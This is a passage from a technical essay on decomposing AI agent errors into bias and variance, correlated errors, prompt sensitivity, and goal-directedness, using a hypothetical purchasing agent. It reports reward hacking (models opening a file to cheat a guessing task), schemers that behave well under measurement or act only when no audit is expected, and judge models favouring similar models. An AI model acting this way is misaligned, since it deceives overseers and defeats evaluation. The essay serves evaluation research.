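Suppose the company runs 100 copies of the erratic agent, one for each warehouse. With $\rho = 0.1$, the typical total miss rises from 20 to about 66. With $\rho = 1$, the copies all order 8 or all order 12, and the total is off by 200, as with the steady agent, but in an unpredictable direction. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$, which is the number of independent errors that would average out equally well. It cannot exceed $1/\rho$. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a committee of a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

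For copies of a single model there is a simple link between this correlation and the decomposition. Give every copy the same question $q$, and let the copies sample their answers independently. Each copy's error is then $b(q)$, the model's bias on that question, plus noise of its own. The noise of two copies is unrelated, so the product of their errors averages $E[b(q)^2]$. If the biases average zero across questions, the correlation between the copies is

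$$\rho = \frac{E[b(q)^2]}{E[b(q)^2] + E[\sigma^2(q)]},$$

which is the share of squared error that is bias. So even a model whose errors are 90% random gains little from more than a few dozen copies.

### Errors that different models share

A company could try to avoid shared errors by buying agents from several developers. To measure how much that helps, researchers have to separate shared mistakes from the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent.

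Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by looking only at questions that both models got wrong and measuring how often they gave the same wrong answer. They used existing results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models picking among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, but the actual average was 60%. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for these other similarities.

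Random picking is a low baseline for how often models should choose the same wrong answer. A question with one tempting wrong answer will produce agreement even between models that share no training data, and a mistake in the answer key will make two correct models look as though they share an error. The reason agents go wrong together hardly matters, though, to a company adding up its losses.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers all questions and uses the probability each model gives to each option. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities, averaged over questions. The chance agreement is

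$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\right)},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models put on the correct answer, $k$ is the number of options on a question, and the bar over the fraction means an average over questions. The measure itself is the share of the possible excess agreement that actually occurs:

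$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two models that each put 70% probability on the right answer to four-option questions would agree 52% of the time by chance, since 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More capable models made more similar errors. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

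Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of having another model check the agent's work. In the same paper, nine models marked other models' free-text answers and gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A second model that audits the purchasing agent may therefore approve mistaken orders that it would have placed itself.

More recent studies also found that models' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people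 disagree and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Even so, the correlation was far higher than human disagreement alone could explain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that a panel of ten open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained the shared errors.

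### Error incoherence and *The Hot Mess of AI*

The best-known attempt to use the decomposition on AI safety questions is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. Their measure, error incoherence, is the share of a model's error that is variance. For a set of questions $q_i$ it is

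$$\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}.$$

At 0, the model makes the same errors every time, and at 1, its errors have no consistent direction. Statisticians usually compute bias and variance by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and reran it on the same task.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several models from the open Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025 or earlier and are now well behind the frontier. The tasks needed a definite right answer because bias can only be defined relative to one.

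| Task | What the model did | How the researchers measured error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Probability given to each option, compared with the correct one |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real software issues as an agent | Which unit tests the code passed |
| Model-Written Evals | Answer questions about matters such as its own survival | Match with the desired answer; for free-text replies, only how much they varied |
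| Synthetic optimizer | Walk step by step to the minimum of a function | Distance of the end point from the minimum |

They collected at least 30 samples per question from the language models. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three samples with each. To check that 30 was enough, they drew 100 samples from o3-mini on GPQA and found that the averages over the whole benchmark settled after about 30 samples. They caution that the figures for individual questions may not have settled, because more samples can turn up rarer answers.

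The main measure for multiple-choice questions replaces squared error with cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Write $y$ for the correct answer, $f$ for the probabilities the model gives on one run, and $\bar f$ for the geometric average of those probabilities over runs, rescaled to sum to one. Then

$$E[\text{CE}(y, f)] = D_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f) + E[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)],$$

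where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The $\bar f$ term on the left of the sum plays the part of squared bias and the other is the variance. Hägele and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which uses squared distances between probabilities, and a plain right-or-wrong measure, and saw the same trends.

The measures can disagree sharply about how much of the error in a single record is variance. Suppose the 1,000 supplier choices were all reruns of one order. Variance makes up 66% of the error when judged by savings and 68% by the Brier score. The right-or-wrong measure gives 100%, because it counts bias only when the most common answer is wrong, and here the most common answer, A, is right. The cross-entropy version, with the paper's method for handling zero probabilities, gives more than 99.9%. Neither of the last two figures reflects the tilt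 toward C that made the record suspicious.

A ratio also doesn't measure the size of the error. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error incoherence is close to 1, but that hardly shows that the model won't pursue a goal against its user's interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors accepted this point but replied that a high ratio would still be good news, because any unwanted goal would then differ between copies of the model and over time.

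If an agent passes a unit test with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, is $p$. When an agent improves from passing 10% of the time to 90%, its error incoherence on that test rises from 0.1 to 0.9 only because it fails less often. Over many tests, the measure is an average pass rate weighted toward the tests the agent fails most. A high value therefore means that the agent often passes the tests it sometimes fails, which is useful to know but very different from being "incoherent" in the ordinary sense.

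### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated sampling

The most robust finding by Hägele and colleagues is that error incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. The pattern held across their tasks and frontier models. On SWE-bench, incoherence rose with the number of actions the agent took. The levels and slopes varied. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. On GPQA, all the tested sizes of Qwen3 followed nearly the same line, though the larger ones were more accurate.

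Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs still had substantially higher error incoherence, while accuracy was about the same in both halves.

Although that comparison holds the question fixed, the questions themselves could still explain the result. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly reach only one or two of the options, while a long argument can reach several. Any reasoner would then spread its answers more widely on its longer attempts. This is hard to check because, with 30 samples per question, the researchers could form only two groups. The correlation seems solid and is useful to a company deciding which runs to review, but it is weaker evidence that long reasoning makes a model reason less coherently.

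Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a different effect from the model thinking longer unprompted. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives the model more chance to backtrack and correct itself, though the developers don't publish how these settings work.

The results on model size are mixed. On easy questions, Qwen3's error incoherence fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, in a trend the paper calls noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 showed roughly the same pattern, except that Llama 3's incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions. But the abstract emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent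 "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls this emphasis selective and notes that Gemma 3 became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions.

An author answered that a survey and the synthetic optimizer both show a clear rise with intelligence or size. But neither is much evidence about language models at work. In the survey, five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. These rankings are opinions, and the raters' idea of coherence may not match the share of variance in repeated answers.

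The synthetic optimizer is more interesting. Hägele and colleagues took a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 (x-b)^\top A\,(x-b),$$

which has its minimum at $b$. The matrix $A$ makes the bowl 50 times steeper in one direction than in another. A conventional optimizer walked downhill in small steps of equal length, and the researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths, each with 4,096 steps. They then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to read a position written out in digits and predict the next step. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. To test them, the researchers let each one walk 2,048 steps on its own from 4,096 different starting points, and compared where it ended up with the true minimum.

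Larger models got closer to the minimum, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same were true of advanced AI, systematic pursuit of the wrong goal would become a smaller share of its failures.

The critics' objection is strongest for this experiment. A small model stalls because it can't follow the path, not because it has a goal of stopping halfway, but the measure counts the consistent part of that failure as bias. The faster fall in bias may therefore show only that larger models are more able. An author replied that a lack of ability can itself produce a steady tendency to behave in some way. That is true, and it is why the measure can't tell a tendency that comes from inability from one that comes from a goal.

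"Variance" also means something different in this experiment than in the language-model experiments, where it comes from rerunning the same question. Here it comes from starting in different places, because the small models always chose their most probable next digit and a second run from the same starting point would have followed exactly the same path.

Repeated sampling, or ensembling, gave the clearest result. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change, as the theory predicts. In the crate example, averaging 32 orders would cut the erratic agent's typical miss from 2 crates to about 0.35, but the steady agent's would still be 8. The paper notes that ensembling is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't go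 back and try again. A company can average 32 proposed orders before it places one, but it can't do the same with payments it has already sent.

*The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence" in the abstract published by the ICLR conference. After criticism, the researchers changed this to "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. In a reply to the critical post, one of them conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and proposed the still narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single run resemble each other. The distinction matters because an agent can be highly organized within each run and still behave differently between runs. A commenter on the post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomize, so a perfect player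 could appear incoherent on this measure.

The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and presents the work as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. It still argues that these failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. An author defended extrapolating from small systems, arguing that such trends have often held up as models grew and are a better guide than thought experiments. That may be true for the size of the errors, but extrapolation doesn't help much in identifying their cause, which the experiments did not measure. The post also makes an important exception for models that coherently pursue a badly chosen goal their developers did train for. The purchasing company could create this problem with a poorly designed savings score.

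### Bias without a goal, and goals that look like noise

Some very consistent errors clearly have no goal behind them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions. These errors come from a shared misconception, often because one wrong option looks attractive, rather than from a shared wish to get Colombian law wrong.

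The same pattern appears in judgments with no answer key. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 models to rate the teaching in transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons. The models agreed with each other much more than with trained human raters, and their ratings often ran opposite to how much the students learned. Polling several models made the mismatch with learning worse. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, and Hardy and Kim suggest that common training data accounts for much of the rest. A developer who saw only one of these models consistently favor weaker teachers might suspect that it was pursuing a goal of its own.

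So if the 300 orders for C are the same on every rerun, the company can rule out sampling noise. A misread crate price, a misunderstood instruction or a preference for C could each still be the cause.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss errors because they vary. Suppose an agent buys from A unless some condition holds, in which case it deliberately buys from C. The condition holds in a fraction $r$ of runs, without the investigator knowing. Each order for C loses 4, so the squared bias is $16r^2$ and the variance is $16r(1-r)$. Error incoherence is therefore $1-r$, which means the agent looks more random the less often it acts on its goal. If it does so in one run out of 100, error incoherence is 0.99, and a test of 30 runs would miss the behavior entirely about 74% of the time.

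This possibility was a point of dispute over the Hot Mess paper. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well when measured and pursue another goal later. An author replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. The reply holds only if enough of the test runs include the conditions under which the model pursues its other goal. If no runs do, there is no error to decompose, and if only a few do, most of the error will count as variance.

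An investigator can do better by recording what differed between runs. If $z$ is some recorded feature, such as the time of day or whether the prompt mentions an audit, the variance splits again:

$$\text{Var}(x) = E[\text{Var}(x \mid z)] + \text{Var}(E[x \mid z]).$$

The term $\text{Var}(E[x \mid z])$ is the part of the variance that the feature predicts. For the agent with the hidden condition, that condition would account for all the variance if the investigator recorded it, and the agent would be perfectly consistent within each group of runs. True sampling noise should stay unpredictable whatever the investigator records. A feature that predicts the errors need not reveal a goal. In the GPQA tests, for example, part of what the paper counts as variance comes from swapping the worked examples in the prompt, and a model that changes its answer for that reason is probably just sensitive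 to how someone asked the question.

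## Errors that depend on the wording of the prompt

Rerunning one prompt many times shows how an agent behaves under that prompt. A bias found this way may disappear when someone rewords the request or reorders the options. Researchers use the term prompt sensitivity for changes in behavior caused by wording, order or format that should not matter to the task.

Suppose the purchasing software lists C first, and the agent picks C on 80% of reruns. When the company moves C to second or third place without changing the offers, the agent picks it only 5% of the time. Over 1,000 orders, choosing C would cost the company $3.2 million in the first layout and $200,000 in either of the others. An investigator who tested only the first layout would report a large systematic error toward C, while one who tested only the second would report an occasional slip.

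### Splitting the variance between wording and sampling

Splitting the variance by a recorded feature, as for the agent with the hidden condition, also separates wording from sampling. Statisticians call the rule the law of total variance. Let $x$ be 1 when the agent picks C and 0 otherwise, and let the feature $z$ be the prompt. Then $\text{Var}(E[x \mid z])$ measures how much C's share differs between prompts, and $E[\text{Var}(x \mid z)]$ is the average variation among reruns of a single prompt. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If C appears equally often in each place, its average share is 30% and the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. List order contributes

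$$\frac{(0.80-0.30)^2 + 2(0.05-0.30)^2}{3} = 0.125,$$

and sampling contributes

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 2(0.05 \times 0.95)}{3} = 0.085.$$

So order accounts for about 60% of the variance.

The company's record also shows an average share of 30%, so list order could explain most of the 300 orders for C. If the software shuffled all three suppliers, though, list order can't be the whole explanation. B would have come first on about 333 orders, but it received only 100 in total, so the agent chose it at most 30% of the time when it came first. An agent that gave the same bonus to whichever supplier came first would choose B more often than C in that position, because B saves more. Coming first must therefore help C more than B, perhaps because of C's crate prices, its name or a mild preference for C that matters only when it comes first.

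The sampling noise also differs between prompts, with a variance of 0.16 when C comes first and 0.0475 otherwise. Designs that use fewer runs can miss this difference. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), for example, estimates sampling noise from ten runs of one standard wording, which may be more or less noisy than other wordings, and estimates wording effects from 30 variants at temperature zero. It sensibly records the variance as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers, because otherwise a model that always refused would appear perfectly stable.

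### How many prompts, and how many runs

The remedy is to sample many prompts that ask for the same thing, run each one repeatedly, and average the results first over the runs and then over the prompts. The first average reduces sampling noise, and the second reduces the effect of particular wordings. Only a pattern that remains after both is a candidate for a stable tendency.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the variance of such an average. With $N$ independently drawn prompts and $M$ runs of each, it is

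$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{NM}.$$

More runs of the same prompts shrink only the second term. If the company can afford 300 runs, and its prompts differ from each other as much as the three list positions do, the typical error in its estimate of C's share would be:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 35 |
| 30 | 10 | 6.7 |
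| 150 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 1 | 2.6 |

Running 300 prompts once each gives the most precise average, but it can't separate the effect of wording from that of sampling, so all 0.21 of the variance would look like an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 10–34% of the variance in its outputs, so this error can be substantial. Using fewer prompts and running each twice loses little precision and lets the company separate the two effects. When there are only a few variants, such as the six possible orders of three suppliers, the company can run them all.

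Averaging over runs removes only errors from the factors the investigator varied. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that if every run uses the same model, temperature and scoring method, adding prompts won't correct for those choices. It recommends repeating the study with different choices, or at least reporting how much the answer depends on them.

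### Does the problem persist in newer models?

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, changed by up to 76 percentage points. Using larger models, more examples or models trained to follow instructions did not remove the sensitivity. LLaMA-2-13B is now obsolete, and later studies differ on how much of the problem remains.

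Some of the variation in measured accuracy across prompt wordings came from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 different templates. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by checking which option label the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what it would have written. With that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model read the written answers and judged whether they matched the correct answer in meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates.

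Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. That seems right for average accuracy, but their human check suggests more caution about single decisions. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On the science questions, 86% were answered either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set, the figure was only 52%. Average accuracy can hide these changes between right and wrong because gains and losses can cancel, as they would for an agent that bought from A under one wording and from C under another.

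*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured these reversals by adding typos, odd spacing, extra punctuation, added context and paraphrases to eight benchmarks. The researchers then split the variance in correctness between the question and the wording. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models. It accounted for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose total variance was smaller. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each prompt once and so counted any sampling noise as an effect of wording.

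How far scores fell depended heavily on the kind of change. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7. These figures are the worst results in each category, so they somewhat exaggerate the typical effect, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. But reasoning may not help much. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering, its average loss under three of the most damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

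Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The evidence still supports treating wording as a possible explanation for an agent's odd choices, especially on hard or closely balanced decisions. A company should also check its own scoring, because ordering software that extracts the last supplier named in a reply would turn "A, with C as a fallback" into an order for C.

### Order effects in purchasing agents

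List order strongly affects purchasing agents. Allouah and colleagues estimated that, for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row affected the models' choices about as much as halving its price. Strong position effects remained when they replaced the web page with a plain text list, so the cause wasn't only how the models processed the image. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. After Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

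"Order" can also combine several factors, such as an option's label and its position. If an option is always labeled C and always comes third, no amount of data will show which of the two matters. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) separates them by assigning letters to products in random order. It also turns pictures of store shelves upside down, so that the top shelf is no longer at the top of the image. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, slightly favored products described as being on the top shelf, whichever way the researchers ordered the text list. Shuffling the lines of text alone therefore wouldn't have removed this preference.

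### Values that change with the question

Prompt sensitivity is a bigger problem when there is no right answer to check against, as when researchers try to measure a model's values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options and asked the models to reply with either a number or the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions. A study that used only one format could therefore have matched a model to the wrong country's values.

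Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that it values human lives differently by nationality. In one test, Khan and colleagues asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and they also found a hierarchy. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

This shows that the forced choices don't establish a strong preference, but they may still reflect a weak one. A neutral answer carries no penalty, and a model trained to avoid offensive statements would probably choose it whether or not it leaned slightly one way. A purchasing agent that says it is indifferent between two suppliers still has to place the order with one of them. If it always chooses the same one, across list orders and wordings, the company has found a stable tendency that the neutral option would have hidden.

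### Different answers at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero may remove sampling noise, but it doesn't remove sensitivity to wording. If the purchasing agent answered with a single token, at temperature zero it would buy from C every time C came first in the list and never otherwise. C's average share would be 33%, and the variance would be 0.222, all of it from list order. Rerunning one prompt wouldn't reveal this variance, because the agent would give the same answer every time.

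Reruns of the same prompt may also differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

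The same prompt can produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. Servers process requests in batches, and the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Many engineers instead blame the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, but the company notes that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives identical results. The differences in token scores usually have no effect. When two tokens are almost tied, however, they can change which one scores higher, and all the later text then builds on that choice.

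To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer changed the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate speed test, the best version took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26.

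Server load could in principle produce a misleading pattern in the purchasing record. If closely balanced orders went to C more often at busy hours, the agent would seem to follow a hidden rule about the time of day. The company could test this by removing the time from the prompt. The pattern would then disappear if the agent had been responding to the stated time, but remain if server load had caused it.

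### An average that hides two patterns

Even with a fixed prompt, an error rate of 30% does not necessarily mean that every run has a 30% chance of an error. In *Model Incrimination*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied a task in which a model had to find a secret number by guessing. After each guess, a program gave feedback of "too high" or "too low", which was correct only 70% of the time. The program's source code showed which file held the number, so the model could cheat by opening that file.

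Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model, often wrote hundreds of paragraphs before its first action. After each paragraph, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the continuation "But maybe we can cheat". In one group of runs, this probability climbed as the reasoning went on, and the model cheated about 80% of the time. In the other group, the probability dropped and cheating soon fell to near zero. The split appeared within the first few paragraphs, before the model had tried anything. The model cheated more in runs where it began by discussing the rules and the grading than in runs where it began with the puzzle itself.

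It is slightly circular to sort runs by how close the model comes to mentioning cheating and then find that the groups cheat at different rates. Restarting runs partway through gives better evidence. The model cheated in 96 of 147 runs restarted from one opening paragraph, and in 63 of 167 restarted from another. A related model, Kimi K2.5, cheated in only 6 of 99 ordinary runs, but when the researchers restarted it from the first paragraph of one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29. This result comes from one paragraph of one run, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

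The purchasing agent could work in the same way. Suppose that 37.5% of its runs start with reasoning that leads to C 80% of the time, and the rest never lead to C. The average is again 30% and the total variance 0.21, but now 0.15 of that variance comes from how the run began. If each run places one order, the company can't distinguish this agent from one with a steady 30% chance of C by rerunning the prompt from the start, because both choose C in 30% of independent runs. To tell them apart, it has to save the opening paragraphs and restart from them many times. If it finds two groups, it can look for what separates them and perhaps stop the bad runs early.

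### Deciding which cues should not matter

A serious objection to averaging over prompts is that the sensitivity to wording may itself be the agent's disposition. An employee who is honest only when the manager is in the room has a stable character trait, but an average over the week would show only that the employee is honest 60% of the time, not that the honesty depends on the manager's presence. On this view, an investigator should map how an agent responds to each situation and should not expect to find one preference underlying all the responses.

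The objection is right about some cues. To apply it, the company first needs to know which changes leave the task the same. Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if it doesn't change the correct answer or remove information needed to reach it. People and a language model checked samples of their altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. For the purchasing agent, a change passes the equivalent test if every supplier still offers the same saving and the company is still asking for the same thing. Shuffling the list passes, but adding "keep a backup supplier active" fails because it changes the task.

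*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* sets a stricter standard by requiring equivalent prompts to also have the same answer format and amount of reasoning. By that standard, some of Khan and colleagues' changes, such as adding a neutral option or asking for reasons first, created a new measurement instead of rewording the same one. Disagreement between the results is therefore weaker evidence that the models' values are unstable.

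A cue can pass these tests and still be a bad one to average over. Mentioning an audit doesn't change any supplier's savings, so it shouldn't affect an agent that cares only about the score. But an agent that secretly favored supplier C would have good reason to behave differently when it expected a check, though not when C moved from first to third in the list. It makes sense for the company to average over a cue if the suspected goal would give the agent no reason to respond to it. Otherwise, the company should report the results with and without the cue separately.

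Cues of the first kind can still cost money. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features, and the shopping agents' purchases of it rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. A supplier that discovered that the top place in the list increases sales could exploit this just as easily, whether or not the agent had any goal. The company would therefore have reason to shuffle the list on every order even after ruling out a preference for C.

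Investigators should also choose their prompts and sort their cues before they see the results. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such studies in advance, as many social scientists do. Otherwise, someone who already suspects the agent can dismiss as unfair any wording that makes C disappear, and someone who wants to clear the agent can keep rewording the request until C disappears.

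## Separating lack of ability from lack of pursuit

Suppose the company has shuffled the list, reworded the request and rerun every order, and the purchasing agent still sends 30% of its orders to C. A goal could produce a pattern this stable, but so could an inability to work out which offer is cheapest. To tell these apart, the company has to measure how well the agent can find the cheapest offer and compare its orders with that, instead of with a perfect record. If the agent does worse on its orders than it is able to, it has abilities that it isn't using for the task.

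### Scoring an agent against its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a number. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{random return}}{\text{best return at that ability} - \text{random return}}.$$

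The return is the total reward the agent earns on the task, averaged over runs. The random return is what it would earn by choosing every action at random. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the researchers have misjudged its ability. A weak agent can perform badly and still score 1 if it couldn't have done better.

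For the purchasing agent, the return is the average saving per order, in thousands of dollars. Choosing at random among savings of 10, 9 and 6 would bring 8.33. To measure ability, the company asks the agent only to rank the three suppliers, many times over, without buying anything. The agent puts A first 98% of the time and B first otherwise. If it always bought from the supplier it ranked first, it would save 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 9 = 9.98 per order. It actually saves 8.7, so

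$$\text{GD} = \frac{8.7 - 8.33}{9.98 - 8.33} \approx 0.22.$$

An agent that used its full ability on 22% of orders and chose at random on the rest would save the same amount. The saving of 8.7 looks much better than that because it is 87% of the possible saving, but choosing at random would capture 83%.

Now suppose the agent had instead put A first 60% of the time in the ranking test, B 10% and C 30%. With the same purchasing record, its attainable saving would be 8.7 and its score would be 1. A comparison with a perfect optimizer gives about 0.22 in both cases.

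The agent saves $1,300 less per order than a perfect buyer would, and the ranking test also lets us split this loss by cause. At 98% accuracy, ranking errors account for $20 and unused ability for the other $1,280. Ranking errors also can't explain the 300 orders for C, because they would send about 20 orders in 1,000 to B and none to C.

This only works if the test presents the prices as the real orders do. If the company converted C's crate prices to unit prices for the test, the test would measure an easier skill, and the company would wrongly attribute the gap between test and real orders to a lack of pursuit. The comparison should also assume no more information than the agent had. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make long series of decisions, compares each agent with a reference policy that lacks the same information. If the reference policy had access to hidden facts,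 the comparison would mix losses from not knowing something with losses from knowing it and failing to act. If A cut its prices and nobody told the purchasing agent, the missed savings would not be evidence about the agent's goals.

### The block-stacking experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested the measure by having language models stack imaginary blocks with typed commands. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The researchers built four tasks from parts that they could also test separately.

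| Task | What the model had to do | What the researchers tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating the height of one block |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Choose the division, then build it despite random slips and distracting text | The same skills, plus building two specified towers |
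| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the skills above |

They then simulated an agent that makes full use of these skills. For Information Gathering, the simulation took the blocks from a real run and added to each true height an error drawn from the model's errors on the estimation test. It then picked the two blocks that looked tallest and recorded their true heights. The attainable return was the average over 10,000 simulations, and the random return was the average for two random blocks. Simulations of the larger tasks chained the skills together. For Cognitive Effort, the simulation drew a number of divisions that the model had managed to list, added an error to the height of each, picked the one that looked best, and applied the model's typical selection mistakes.

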